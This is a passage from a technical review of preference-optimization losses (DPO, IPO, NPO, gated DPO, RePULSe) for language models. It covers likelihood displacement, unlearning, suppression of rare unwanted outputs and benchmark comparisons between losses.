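To find out where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other prompts and random sentences.

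By the end of DPO training, all of these responses had become less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen responses. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, whereas supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves only from −130 to −90. The rise shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated at each position, although −63 isn't the log-probability of any single text, because the most likely tokens need not form a sentence together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration makes repeated phrases more common.

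The downward push was still partly selective. Rewordings of the rejected response fell in likelihood faster than rewordings of the chosen one, although training used neither. Some of the suppression therefore carried over to new wordings of the same bad answer.

More supervised training before DPO made the probabilities of all the responses fall faster. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) helps explain why. Supervised training on a chosen response at first also raises the probability of similar responses, including the rejected one. Once the model has learned the chosen response well, this effect fades and the similar responses become less likely. A long supervised stage therefore leaves a more concentrated distribution, with the rejected response in a less likely part of it.

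This led Ren and Sutherland to a counterintuitive remedy. They train on both responses during the supervised stage and only then run DPO, so the rejected response is no longer rare when DPO starts pushing it down. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 1,000 held-out prompts. The table shows the percentage of the time that two judge models preferred the new procedure to the usual one.

| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
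|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the model trained with the new procedure gave slightly worse answers, as expected, since it had been trained to imitate bad ones. After DPO, its answers were judged better, though the margin varied widely between judges. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which were less common under the new procedure, so it may understate the benefit. The remedy is risky for insults or dangerous instructions because it first teaches the model to produce them and then relies on DPO to remove the behavior.

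In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect the same effect in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. The share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training, which suggests that it kept returning to the same few approaches. The model itself wrote the answers that training pushed down, so few of them were extremely rare. The evidence for squeezing is also indirect, because other causes could produce the same result.

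### When each loss stops pushing

A loss can limit squeezing by weakening its push on a rejected response whose probability has already fallen. The next table shows the push as a fraction of its starting strength at $\beta = 0.1$, assuming that the loss uses a reference model and the chosen response's probability stays fixed. The hinge and squared links have a target margin of 10.

| Fall in rejected log-probability | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
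|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

All of these brakes respond to the change since training began, not to how rare the output was at the start. In the four-response example, when G's probability reaches 0.97, R's log-probability has fallen by about 8, but DPO still pushes at 61% of its starting strength and even IPO at 18%. On a single token, most of the squeezing happens before either link function stops it.

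*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images and text. It attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weighting often leaves the gradient term for the rejected response too large.

A margin target also allows the probabilities of both responses to fall together. Cal-DPO, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a separate squared term for each response. These terms pull the chosen log-probability towards $1/(2\beta)$ above its reference value and the rejected one towards the same distance below its own. SPPO's two squared targets work similarly. Such a loss pushes a rejected response back up when its probability has fallen too far, even if the margin is still too small.

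*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer instead of the loss. It attributes squeezing to errors that the downward push amplifies in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization favors solutions where the surrounding loss is flat, and the paper's theory predicts that this limits the errors' growth.

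### Gating the push on rare responses

Gradient-gated DPO makes the push depend on how rare the rejected response is now. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g\,g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(q - \tau)\big)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, as in DPO, and $q$ measures how likely the rejected response is. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing the gate.

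In the sequence-level version, $q$ is the average per-token probability, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. The gate is 0.99 when $q$ is 0.20, 0.08 when $q$ is 0.05, and about 0.007 at its lowest. In the token-level version, $q$ is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and $\tau$ is 0.005. This gate cannot fall below 0.44, so its effect is much weaker than the sequence-level gate's can be.

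The gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the pair weight up. Suppose the rejected log-probability has fallen by 40 and the chosen one hasn't changed. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's logistic slope is then 0.018. With a gate of 0.44 it is 0.148, so the chosen response is pushed up eight times as hard. At this depth, the token-level gate protects the chosen response by giving it more than twice the rejected one's weight, while still pushing the rejected one down harder than DPO does (0.065 against 0.018).

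Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses by training Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic HH. The table shows the average change in log-probability since the end of supervised training.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
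| Gated DPO, sequence-level | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, token-level | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

DPO lowered the probability of unrelated responses slightly more than that of the rejected responses it was supposed to suppress. With the sequence-level gate, rejected responses fell by 5.9 more than unrelated ones. The comparison is rough because the totals depend on each text's length and starting probability, but it suggests that much of DPO's large drop in rejected responses came from a general loss of probability rather than specific suppression.

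IPO and the sequence-level gate happened to produce the same average margin, 8.48, but IPO lowered unrelated responses more than five times as much. We can therefore infer little about the side effects from the margin. Combining the gate with IPO turned the small drop in chosen responses into a gain of about 1. Ren and Sutherland's remedy (second row) did not help the chosen responses here, although it protected some of the unrelated ones.

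Squeezing was far from universal. On Anthropic HH, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised them by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. These runs lasted five or six epochs, longer than is usual for DPO, which gives squeezing more time to develop.

Gating also weakens suppression. A fall of 7.31 in log-probability still makes the rejected text about 1,500 times less likely, but in LLaMA-7B the token-level version left rejected responses slightly more likely than before training. Two judge models preferred the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, though the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

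Neither gate would close for the earlier example, an insult that the model rarely begins but then continues predictably. Its average per-token probability is 0.84, and the least likely tenth of its tokens still includes some with probability 0.9. The loss would treat this response almost exactly as DPO does.

Removing too much of the downward push may also hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of the two halves of the DPO loss. The rejected half had no clear effect on where the model ended up on familiar data, but it shaped the model's behavior on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

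### A floor under rejected tokens

*SLIME* goes further than a gate and actively raises rejected tokens that have become too unlikely. With its default settings, it adds this penalty to the loss, averaged over the tokens $t$ of the rejected response:

$$0.1 \cdot \mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log p_t - 1.25\big)^{2.5}, \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$$

The penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly once a token's probability drops below about 0.29. Its upward push on the token's log-probability is 0.03 at a probability of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.01 and 3.4 at 0.001.

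The preference term pushes the same tokens down with a force that never exceeds about 1.2 on the same scale. The term multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, and it stops pushing completely when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 1.5. The two forces balance at a token probability of roughly 0.015, and below that the penalty is always stronger.

When an unwanted behavior is rare, this floor makes it more likely instead of less. For example, if the model begins an insult with a probability of 0.001, the direct push on that first token is upwards.

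On Gemma3-4B, removing the penalty lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.74. The Arena-Hard score fell from 13.1 to 12.1, which is within the margin of error. Removing the supervised term on the chosen response lowered the scores more, to 5.21 and 11.1. Both benchmarks measure general answer quality, so they wouldn't reveal an increase in a rare bad behavior.

### Unlearning as a test of the link

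Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data, such as private information, from a trained model. The simplest methods only lower the probability of a set of texts, called the forget set, and use no chosen responses, so unlearning is a clean test of the link function.

The oldest of these methods, gradient ascent, minimizes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the forget set. Its push never weakens, however unlikely the text has become. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replace it with the DPO loss minus the chosen response:

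$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

This weight starts at 1 and falls along the same curve as the logistic row in the table above. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and negative preference optimization (NPO) becomes gradient ascent. For every $\beta$, the two methods are identical at the first step and differ only over many steps, so a single NPO step of size 5 would squeeze the four-response example just as badly as gradient ascent does.

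To see how large it becomes, suppose one unit of push lowers a text's log-probability by 1. The fall $d$ under NPO then satisfies $\beta d + e^{\beta d} = 1 + 2\beta t$ after a total step size of $t$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gives:

| Total step size | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression. The distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof requires at least as many parameters as forget examples, and little overlap between those examples. In a language model, texts about the same subject overlap a lot, so the theorem describes the mechanism but doesn't guarantee the outcome. NPO also only slows the movement away from the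 starting model and never stops it.

They tested the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama-2-7B-chat model was first trained on all the authors, then trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The goal was to match a model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. A statistical test compared the two models' answers, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as successful forgetting.

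When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the target at the sixth step and then got sharply worse. Stopping in time would have helped, but the best step to stop at varied between cases without a clear pattern. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed the test. At 10%, only NPO combined with a supervised loss on the remaining data passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a tuned weight on that supervised loss, the combination passed even at 90%.

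The supervised loss improved both forgetting and general ability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. When they gave the supervised loss too much weight, the model forgot less.

Each method also replaced the forgotten answers with something different. Gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response made the model claim ignorance on common-sense questions too. NPO with the supervised loss gave fluent answers with false details about the forgotten authors. That counts as success in unlearning, because a model never trained on text about those authors would also make something up. But a developer trying to stop a model from inventing facts would be replacing one unwanted behavior with another.

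## Are behaviors that seldom appear in the training pairs suppressed at all?

A pairwise loss directly changes the probability of only the responses in its pairs. The earlier comparisons of "G over C" with "G over R" used one pair of each kind and did not account for how often each kind occurs. If the responses in the pairs come from the model itself, a behavior the model rarely produces is also rare in the training data.

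In 10,000 samples from the four-response example, C appears about 2,000 times and R about 10 times. Suppose a developer combines these samples at random into 5,000 pairs, and raters always prefer G and N to C and R but choose at random within each group. C then loses to G or N about 1,600 times, and R loses to them about 8 times.

The general formula for a whole dataset gives the expected pull on a response $y$, per pair, when the policy generates both responses independently:

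$$2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,a(y)\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\big[P(y \succ y')\,w(y,y') - P(y' \succ y)\,w(y',y)\big]$$

The response's own probability $p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands in front of everything else, whatever the link and contrast. The response weight $a(y)$ only multiplies it. With equal pair weights, the product of the two is:

| Contrast | C | R | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.032 | 14 |
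| Log-probability | 0.20 | 0.001 | 200 |
| Log-odds | 0.25 | 0.001 | 250 |
| Raw probability | 0.04 | 0.000001 | 40,000 |

A power contrast with $\alpha = 1$ has a response weight of $1/p$ for one-token responses, which would cancel the factor exactly, but only on average. C would get 2,000 pushes of strength 5, and R would get 10 pushes of strength 1,000. A batch with no R would still not push on R.

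### The pull fades as the behavior becomes rare

At the DPO optimum calculated earlier, C has a probability of 0.0046 and R has a probability of 0.000023. Another 10,000 samples from a model at this optimum would contain C about 46 times. They would contain R 0.23 times on average, so about four in five such sets of samples would not contain R at all.

How fast a behavior disappears depends on whether the pull on each answer shrinks as the model gives that answer less often. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and let $p$ be the probability of the bad one. If the pull on each answer is proportional to how often the model gives it, $1/p$ grows by a roughly constant amount per step once $p$ is small, so going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many steps as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If training instead repeats a fixed pair at every step, each tenfold reduction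 takes the same number of steps, as long as the pair weight stays near its starting value.

A rare output can also lose probability indirectly when another output gains it, because probabilities must sum to one. In the example, R's log-probability initially falls at a rate of 0.069 per unit of step size under DPO with $\beta = 1$. R's own comparisons account for 0.0008 of that, or about 1%. The rest comes mainly from G, which gains probability because it is preferred to C. The log-probability of the harmless output N falls for the same reason, at a rate of 0.049. This indirect effect also fades, because G wins fewer comparisons once C is rare.

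### The same weighting as in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning has the same factor. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, samples responses from the policy and raises or lowers the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward minus a baseline $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

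When all pairs have equal weight and the loss uses the log contrast, the expected update from on-policy pairs has exactly this form. The reward is the response's average probability of being preferred to another sample from the policy, and the baseline is one half.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove a version of this for IPO without assuming equal pair weights. If the current policy generates every pair, the average IPO gradient on a response is proportional to

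$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big[P(y \succ \pi_\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_\theta)$ is the average chance of winning. This is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, for a game in which the model competes against a copy of itself. The squared link becomes the penalty term. DPO on the policy's own samples generally pursues a different objective, although the RLHF optimum is still a point where its gradient vanishes if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

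*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) connects DPO to K-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, the K-GRPO gradient is a sum of the same pairwise terms as DPO's, with different positive weights. Changing these weights, which include how often each pair occurs, can reverse the net push on an output, as it did for C in the four-pair batch used to compare link functions. The paper's conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimization therefore doesn't follow.

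### Pairs from another source

A fixed dataset from another source removes the factor $p$. If it contains equally many copies of "G over C" and "G over R", DPO initially pushes C and R down equally hard. R stays in the training pairs however rarely the model comes to produce it, which also allows squeezing.

Off-policy pairs can make a large difference when the model already behaves well most of the time. In the refusal experiments described earlier, training on the models' own pairs, which mostly contained two refusals, made the models refuse less, but training on human-labeled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer did not.

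A fixed dataset may contain other models' failures but not those of the model being trained. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that one DPO step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to the response's frequency in the data times the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance the current model implies. The log-probability of a response that never appears therefore doesn't change. The theorem treats each response as if it had its own separate score, which is too strict even for a single softmax, where outputs outside the pair can also lose probability.

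A developer can also generate new pairs between rounds of training. In the same paper's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the starting model wrote responses and a reward model selected the preferred ones for a round of DPO. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and this rose to 58.6% after a second round with preferred responses from the newly trained model. These gains reflect improved preferred responses and don't measure how well the rejected ones cover the model's remaining failures.

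Calandriello and colleagues propose a compromise called IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The mixture multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. With equal powers and the policy at the DPO optimum, 10,000 samples would contain C about 330 times and R about 1.6 times on average. Mixing in the reference model keeps suppressed outputs from vanishing from the data, but R remains scarce because it was already rare in the reference model.

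### Does the sampling distribution change the end point?

The factor $p$ slows training but doesn't by itself change where training ends. At the minimum for the four-response example under the log contrast, the expected pull on every response is zero. Because $p$ is positive, the sum it multiplies must be zero. With unlimited data and training, R would therefore be suppressed as thoroughly as C.

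The source of the pairs can still affect that minimum through the opponents each response meets. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this with the exact solution for IPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{W(y)/\tau}$$

$W(y)$ is the average chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 95%. A is the best response because it beats both others. If C makes up 80% of the samples and A and B 10% each, A has an average win rate of 0.545 and B has 0.855, so IPO favors B. If C makes up only 10% and A and B share the rest equally, A has 0.528 and B has 0.523, so IPO slightly favors A. The response that replaces a suppressed response like C can therefore depend on how common the suppressed response was in the data.

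When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, IPO always ranks the responses correctly, but the sampling distribution still affects the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Otherwise, the solution depends on the sampling distribution even with infinite data.

They also simulated repeated training, in which each new policy helps to generate the next round of pairs and may become part of the next reference model. They used human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset to build preference tables, each covering four responses. Of these tables, 118 had circular preferences and 4,924 had a strong, consistent order. With a consistent order, nearly all the probability moved to the best response when more of the pairs were sampled on-policy and the reference model followed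 the policy more closely. This suppresses bad responses thoroughly but also removes good alternatives. With circular preferences, the same settings often made the policy oscillate, so a response that had become rare could return. A fixed reference model and some off-policy data made the process more stable. Each simulated round uses the exact solution, so the simulations don't include the risk that a finite sample contains no R.

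That risk matters with finite data. If R's true win rate is 12%, an estimate from ten independent comparisons has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. For C, with the same win rate but 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that on-policy data can nevertheless be far more efficient overall. The number $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how poorly the sampling policy covers the target policy. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, a method that samples only from the initial policy needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is $10{,}000\,C_{\text{cov}}$ comparisons against $4.6\,C_{\text{cov}}$. Each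 on-policy round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter under the target.

This is a strong argument for using on-policy data to find good responses, but a weak one for rare bad responses, because the policy covers R less and less as it improves. The proof also assumes that the target policy's responses vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction of the feature space. If each of the four responses had its own feature, that minimum could be no larger than about 0.00003 at the DPO optimum, because R has almost no probability there. Kim, Yun and colleagues also describe a sampler that chooses informative comparisons before training. The sampler needs only two rounds, and its guarantee doesn't depend on coverage or on this minimum.

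### RePULSe

Another approach is to search for the model's remaining bad outputs during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem described above, in which the model stops producing the outputs that training still needs to suppress as reinforcement learning succeeds. Over billions of queries, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would still happen thousands of times.

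Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad outputs. This sampler aims at the distribution

$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}$$

which favors low-reward outputs, especially those the policy is still most likely to give. The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly it favors them. Because the sampler only approximates this distribution, the method reweights its samples by the ratio of the two probabilities. Each update to the policy then combines ordinary REINFORCE with a term that directly lowers the log-probability of the bad samples.

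In the following table, the rewards of C and R are again 2 lower than those of G and N. The last row uses $\kappa = 5$ and a perfect sampler.

| Source of 10,000 samples | C | R |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,000 | 10 |
| DPO optimum | 46 | 0.23 |
| RePULSe's target at the DPO optimum | 9,850 | 49 |

At the original model's probabilities, the target would contain R about 50 times, so R's frequency in the target hardly changes as the policy improves. C is still 200 times as frequent as R, because the target multiplies both by the same factor. RePULSe therefore keeps the overall number of bad outputs steady without making rare ones as frequent as common ones.

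The choice of loss on these samples matters too. Zhao and colleagues avoided unlikelihood training because it only weakly lowers the probability of rare tokens. They also tried REINFORCE on the bad samples alone, using their average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of outputs that were bad but not the worst, and the model soon learned to give them. A preference pair with two bad responses has the same flaw, since it pushes up the probability of one of them.

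#### The two-token experiment

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. The outputs were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly, even if none appeared in a sample. They added up the listed tokens' probabilities at the first position and after every possible first token.

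Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. This is direct evidence for the frequency argument, because the comparison didn't depend on observing rare events.

This run had no KL penalty, however, and the replacement text was poor. Near the end of training, typical outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier scored as harmless. With a strong penalty, the model gave varied and sensible answers such as "world leader", and RePULSe still had a lower probability of bad outputs than the alternatives at a similar reward after subtracting the penalty.

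#### Larger models and the trade-off

The next experiments used a mix of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial training prompts. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Threshold for a bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
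| Test prompts (held out) | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 4 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models, so the researchers gave it half as many policy updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs. In the first setting, the advantage appeared where bad outputs were least frequent. A larger weight on the suppression term made bad outputs less frequent but lowered the average return.

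With a KL penalty, the policy with the highest return still gives bad outputs some probability, so any policy that makes them less likely must have a lower return.

One trained model produced 50,000 test samples in the first setting and 10,000 in the second, so the tests could provide little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 50,000 and one in 10,000, respectively. The same reward model guided the training and identified the bad outputs, so both training and testing would miss harmful text that it scored too highly.

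It is uncertain whether RePULSe would work for much larger models. The experiments used short outputs and fairly strong KL penalties, under which training came close to converging. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell well behind methods that had twice as many policy updates. A model that rarely misbehaves may also give the sampler too few examples to learn from. The sampler is a model trained to be harmful, and a capable one could do damage if someone stole it.

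### Does suppression spread to outputs outside the data?

Almost no long response appears twice, so every method here can suppress a behavior only if lowering the probability of one wording also lowers that of others. There is evidence that this happens for close variants. In the squeezing experiments, unseen rewordings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of chosen ones. RePULSe's suppression also carried over to held-out prompts of the same kinds as its training prompts.

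As a simpler alternative to RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward of every output below a threshold. A looser threshold, which also penalized milder outputs, reduced the worst outputs more than a threshold set at the level used for evaluation. They suspect that the model generalized from the milder outputs to the worse ones. If so, a developer might suppress a rare, severe behavior partly by penalizing a common, mild one, but this was a preliminary test on the smaller model.

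RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that appends an optimized string of tokens to a prompt. That test covered only ten prompts, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 samples was bad.

Generalization seems much weaker between unrelated outputs. In the single-step DPO test described earlier, a response similar to the chosen one gained probability, while an unrelated one barely changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO may not suppress failures that are missing from its data, but their experiments didn't include DPO. A direct test would remove every instance of one behavior from the pairs, train with different losses, and measure how often that behavior still occurs.

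Such a test takes many samples with ordinary sampling, since a behavior with probability $p$ appears about once in $1/p$ samples. Newer methods sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes the model's internal activations and estimates probabilities of harmful outputs around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights instead and tests the method on events as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate after training the altered model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than one in ten million. Estimates this imprecise can still distinguish a thousandfold reduction from no reduction.

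## Which losses suppress unwanted behavior best in direct comparisons?

Most comparisons of preference losses use a judge model to rate which of two answers is better. Few researchers have counted how often an unwanted behavior still occurs after training with each loss, so even the most careful comparison provides only indirect evidence about suppression.

### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses under one protocol, using about 651 GPU-days. In the main experiments, they trained each model first with supervised learning on UltraChat (about 208,000 conversations) and then on 61,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$, usually with three or four learning rates. SimPO got only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B, so its score there may be slightly too low.

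ORPO and ASFT improved when their supervised part became a separate training stage. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, this change raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. Tuning $\beta$ in the main set-up then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Much of the performance difference between published losses may therefore come from the training recipe.

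Each of the eight losses is either pairwise, depending only on the margin, or pointwise, like ASFT. The table gives the best length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models, and the average success rate on six mathematics benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 14B model trained on step-by-step solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Type | Score compared | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
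|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | ratio to reference | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | ratio to reference | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | log-probability per token | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | log-odds | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | ratio to reference | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | ratio to reference | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | ratio to reference | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
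| ASFT | pointwise | log-odds | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, each of the four pairwise losses beat each of the four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70 (p = 0.014). The pattern also held on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3B the differences were small, and on a summarization task win rates were between 87% and 93% for all eight losses.

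The grouping is imperfect because Cal-DPO also contains an ordinary logistic loss on the margin. A stricter test keeps the score fixed and changes only how it enters the loss. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version reached 31.6% on the 14B mathematics tests and the pointwise version reached 29.2%. With the forward KL score from f-DPO, the pairwise version reached 28.4% and the pointwise version reached 27.5%.

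Using odds instead of a ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference. On Llama 8B, the best pairwise loss, ORPO, and the worst pointwise loss, ASFT, both use log-odds. Both also normalize by length and drop the reference model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the odds. The contrast function may still matter, since the forward KL score did 4.4 points worse than DPO on the 14B mathematics tests, a larger gap than any between the pairwise and pointwise losses in the table.

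The reference model mattered more for stability than for the best score. When the loss included a reference ratio, results were less likely to deteriorate as the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ changed.

### Why pairwise losses might give better answers

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, which is the average score $r$ of all the responses to one prompt. Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair leaves the margin unchanged, so a pairwise loss does not directly change this average, whereas a pointwise loss usually does.

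Take the ASFT form, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, and two pairs that both have a margin of 2:

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Pairwise logistic push | Pointwise push |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.27, −0.27 |
| 3, 1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.05, −0.73 |

The pairwise loss treats the two pairs alike, but the pointwise loss pushes the rejected score in the second pair down hard even though the model already ranks that pair correctly. The researchers argue that this uses capacity the model could have applied to pairs it still gets wrong. A large model on an easy task has enough capacity to lower these scores and also correct the misranked pairs, while a small model on a hard task has too little for either, so the difference between the two losses should be largest between these extremes.

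They tested this idea by training tiny networks to rank two numbers and adding a prompt bias that raised both scores by 0.9 for half of the prompts. Without the bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy. With it, pairwise losses had a clear advantage in networks with three hidden units, but the advantage disappeared above four. The 8B model also showed more prompt bias after pairwise training, while results for the 3B model were mixed. The weak point of this account is that it relies on intermediate difficulty without a separate measure of difficulty, so almost any pattern of gaps could fit it.

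The property that helps pairwise losses here also permits likelihood displacement, so ranking the losses by answer quality may give a different order than ranking them by how safely they suppress a behavior.

None of these benchmarks measures the rate of a bad behavior. If a behavior appears in one answer in 1,000, removing it completely can raise a win rate by at most 0.1 points, well below the standard errors of about 0.8 points on Llama 8B.

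### Comparisons on safety data

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), Alami, Almansoori and colleagues trained the Falcon 11B model on pairs of safer and less safe responses, using DPO, IPO, SLiC, SPPO, NCA and several other losses. They then used a classifier, LlamaGuard 3 8B, to check answers to ordinary and adversarial prompts for six kinds of harmful content. The share of safe answers rose from 57.6% to 99.9%, and average toxicity scores under adversarial prompts fell from above 0.6 to below 0.07. General ability declined, especially in mathematics.

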